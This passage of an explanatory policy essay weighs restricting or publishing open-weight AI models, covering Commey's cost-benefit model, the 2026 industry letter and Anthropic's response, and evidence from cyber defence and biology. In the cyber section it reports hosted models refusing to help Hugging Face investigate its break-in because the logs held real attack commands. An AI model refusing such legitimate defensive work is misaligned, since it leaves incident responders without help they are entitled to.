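extra benefits + harm that defenders prevent > extra opportunistic misuse + ρ × extra one-time loss.

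With Commey's main values, the extra benefits are 0.26 a year, the extra misuse is 0.21 and the last term is 0.13. Defenders would have to prevent at least 0.08 units of harm a year to justify publication. If opportunistic misuse were twice as high, they would have to prevent 0.29.

Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. With the main parameter values, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards does best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards in 7%.

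Those shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 32% of the time with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. Commey also always ranks the benefits of access in the same order, with open weights above controlled access, and calls this the most consequential structural assumption.

All the values in the main example are illustrative. Public records provide release dates, test scores and prices. For example, AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But nobody has measured how long a criminal group needs to get a working substitute, which is not the same as the lag of four to seven months between release dates. Nor has anybody measured how long defenders take to turn access into protection, or how many attackers could act only if a model were released publicly.

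### The dispute after Kimi K3

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, PPC Land relayed an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked each attempt, but the balance inside the administration had since shifted.

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter opposing such restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders can find and fix more problems in models they can inspect,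 and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the reasoning behind a misuse trigger, but they propose no threshold.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run the models, and DoorDash already uses many Chinese models. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, signed only after news coverage had focused on their absence.

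Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post the company published on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants to keep powerful chips out of China, stop the large-scale copying of American models, and require developers to test all models above a certain level of capability, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

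Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and wants tests to settle the question.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too. It sells closed models and, as Masnick notes, has released no open-weight ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* says that closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denies that this was ever the aim. The controls on chips and copying that he does support would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

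Amodei proposes mandatory testing but does not say what result would fail a model or what would happen next. If a developer could not publish a model that failed, the requirement would amount to a ban on open weights above some level of capability. Masnick's accusation that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good still overstates a duty to run tests.

### The cases for fewer and for stricter limits

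*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a broader case against restriction. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce with a less burdensome measure. They would have to consider both the size of the estimated harm and their confidence in the estimate. Banks that stop fraudulent payments and companies that refuse suspicious orders for synthetic DNA can also block the harm. The commentary warns that without open models at the frontier, workers and public agencies would depend on a few companies for essential technology, which it calls "digital feudalism".

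The commentary accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release and a documented reason for the decision. Its weakest premise is that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That was defensible on the evidence in August 2025, but by late 2026 an open-weight model could complete attacks on simulated company networks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on catastrophic risks from AI, argued in its comment to NTIA that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that they will not cause significant harm (MIRI, 2024). MIRI doubted that existing tests could justify such confidence, and it objected to developers imposing extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them.

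MIRI did not think the models of early 2024 posed such risks, and it saw the value of open weights for outside research as a reason to make those models more open. For later models, it wanted governments to fund ways for researchers to study a model's internals without releasing the weights. MIRI sells no models, but it exists to prevent AI catastrophes, so it too has an institutional stake in how seriously governments take the danger.

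The table places the four positions in Commey's terms.

| Position | What to do when the evidence is unclear | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Industry letter | Publish | Many defenders with access add a lot of protection (high η) |
| Amodei | Test before release | The capability may be more useful to attackers, above all in biology (high q_S) |
| AI Frontiers commentary | Publish, after outside evaluation if necessary | Access is very valuable (high b) and the feared losses are unproven |
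| MIRI | Withhold | An irreversible loss could be enormous (high I) |

### Software flaws: evidence on both sides

The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from a restricted release. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The 13 large American organisations in the study more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

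The number of flaws attackers exploited did not change as a result. The share they exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, because more flaws were disclosed. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws and later 14 of 2,000, the share halves. More encouragingly, flaws were about 70% less likely to be already under attack when disclosed, which fits the idea that defenders were finding them before attackers did.

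Mosk could see when companies issued fixes but not when customers installed them. The study also compares a strong model with weaker ones and does not test what happens when everyone gets the strong model, so it supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports the industry letter. Selective access also left companies outside the programme, especially in excluded countries, without the same help. Independent researchers made up for some of this. Those who had worked only on the selected companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

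*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing equal access. It tested seven AI systems on both exploiting and repairing the same flaws, whose solutions were not public, in five software environments. On average, the systems scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in three. The table shows five of the seven systems, with scores from 0 to 1.

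| Model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Both open-weight models in the table were better at attacking than repairing, but five environments are a small sample, and attacks and repairs are judged by different standards. Repairs were sometimes incomplete. In 92 of 524 tests in which a defender had stopped the original attack, another attack worked.

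The speed of finding flaws and the speed of fixing them each limit defence. In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which AI makes both attackers and defenders four times faster. Exploits become four times as frequent, rising from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only attackers use AI, the rate rises to 13.23. In this example, once attackers have AI, defenders face fewer exploits if they use it too, but still more than when neither side had it. Both papers' results are calculated from assumed rates, not measured from actual attacks.

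Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools when there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers don't have this concern.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Commey explains that hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and that running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also kept those records private. One case does not show how often this happens. Meeting this need also does not require public weights, since a provider could give vetted incident teams a private copy or a tested way to lift the safeguards in an emergency.

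### Biological threats: mostly argument

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI proposal, also gives biological weapons as a possible case where defence is too difficult. Neither source supports the point with an experiment.

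The difference in timing is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer gives defenders access τ years before the public. In Commey's model, the chance that they have protection in place before publication, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where 1/μ is the average time defenders need. The table uses Commey's λ of 0.95 for attackers and invented times for defenders.

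| Protection and average time needed | Two-week head start | One-year head start | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, one month | 36% | 93% | 93% |
| Replacing hospital equipment, one year | 4% | 44% | 51% |
| New vaccine, three years | 1% | 19% | 26% |

In this example, a year's delay is long enough for most software patches. For vaccines, even permanent withholding usually fails, because attackers tend to find a substitute before a vaccine is ready. If attackers took twice as long to find one, the defenders' chance of finishing first would rise from 26% to 41%.

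Withholding a model probably also hinders defenders less in biology than in software security. Thousands of small teams maintain important software, and a provider cannot vet them all. Vaccine developers and public health agencies are fewer and easier to identify, so they could use a capable model through vetted access. This favours stricter limits on models with dangerous biological abilities than on those that are good only at finding software flaws. Still, the case for stricter limits rests on how long vaccines take and how bad an epidemic could be, since nobody has measured how much access to weights would help an attacker in a real laboratory.

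### When other countries keep publishing

*Beyond the Binary* found that safety practices differ widely across developers and countries, and that there is no common standard for when to publish weights. If one country restricts its models, attackers can therefore still use foreign ones.

Commey's model can show how much this matters, because the rates at which someone might find a substitute through different routes can be added together. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and λ for sophisticated attackers is again 0.95. In an invented split of that total, releases by other developers in the same country contribute 0.25, foreign releases 0.60, and theft and copying 0.10.

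| Who stops publishing comparable models | Remaining λ | Average wait for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 0.95 | 13 months |
| Developers in the same country | 0.70 | 17 months |
| Foreign developers | 0.35 | 34 months |
| Both | 0.10 | 10 years |

In this example, a national restriction gains about four months, or more than seven years if foreign developers have already stopped. Restricting publication in one country can therefore be nearly useless alone but essential to an international agreement.

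The routes are partly connected. Amodei says that copying American models brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier. If so, closing fraudulent accounts on American services would also delay foreign releases. Chip controls might slow the training of future Chinese models, but Commey notes that they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

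The available estimates suggest that a country acting alone would gain several months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate covers AI development in general, but the lag AISI reports for hacking is similar, at four to seven months. Amodei argues that testing has to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

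Forbidding people to use foreign models causes different harms from forbidding developers to publish. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that signed the industry letter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.
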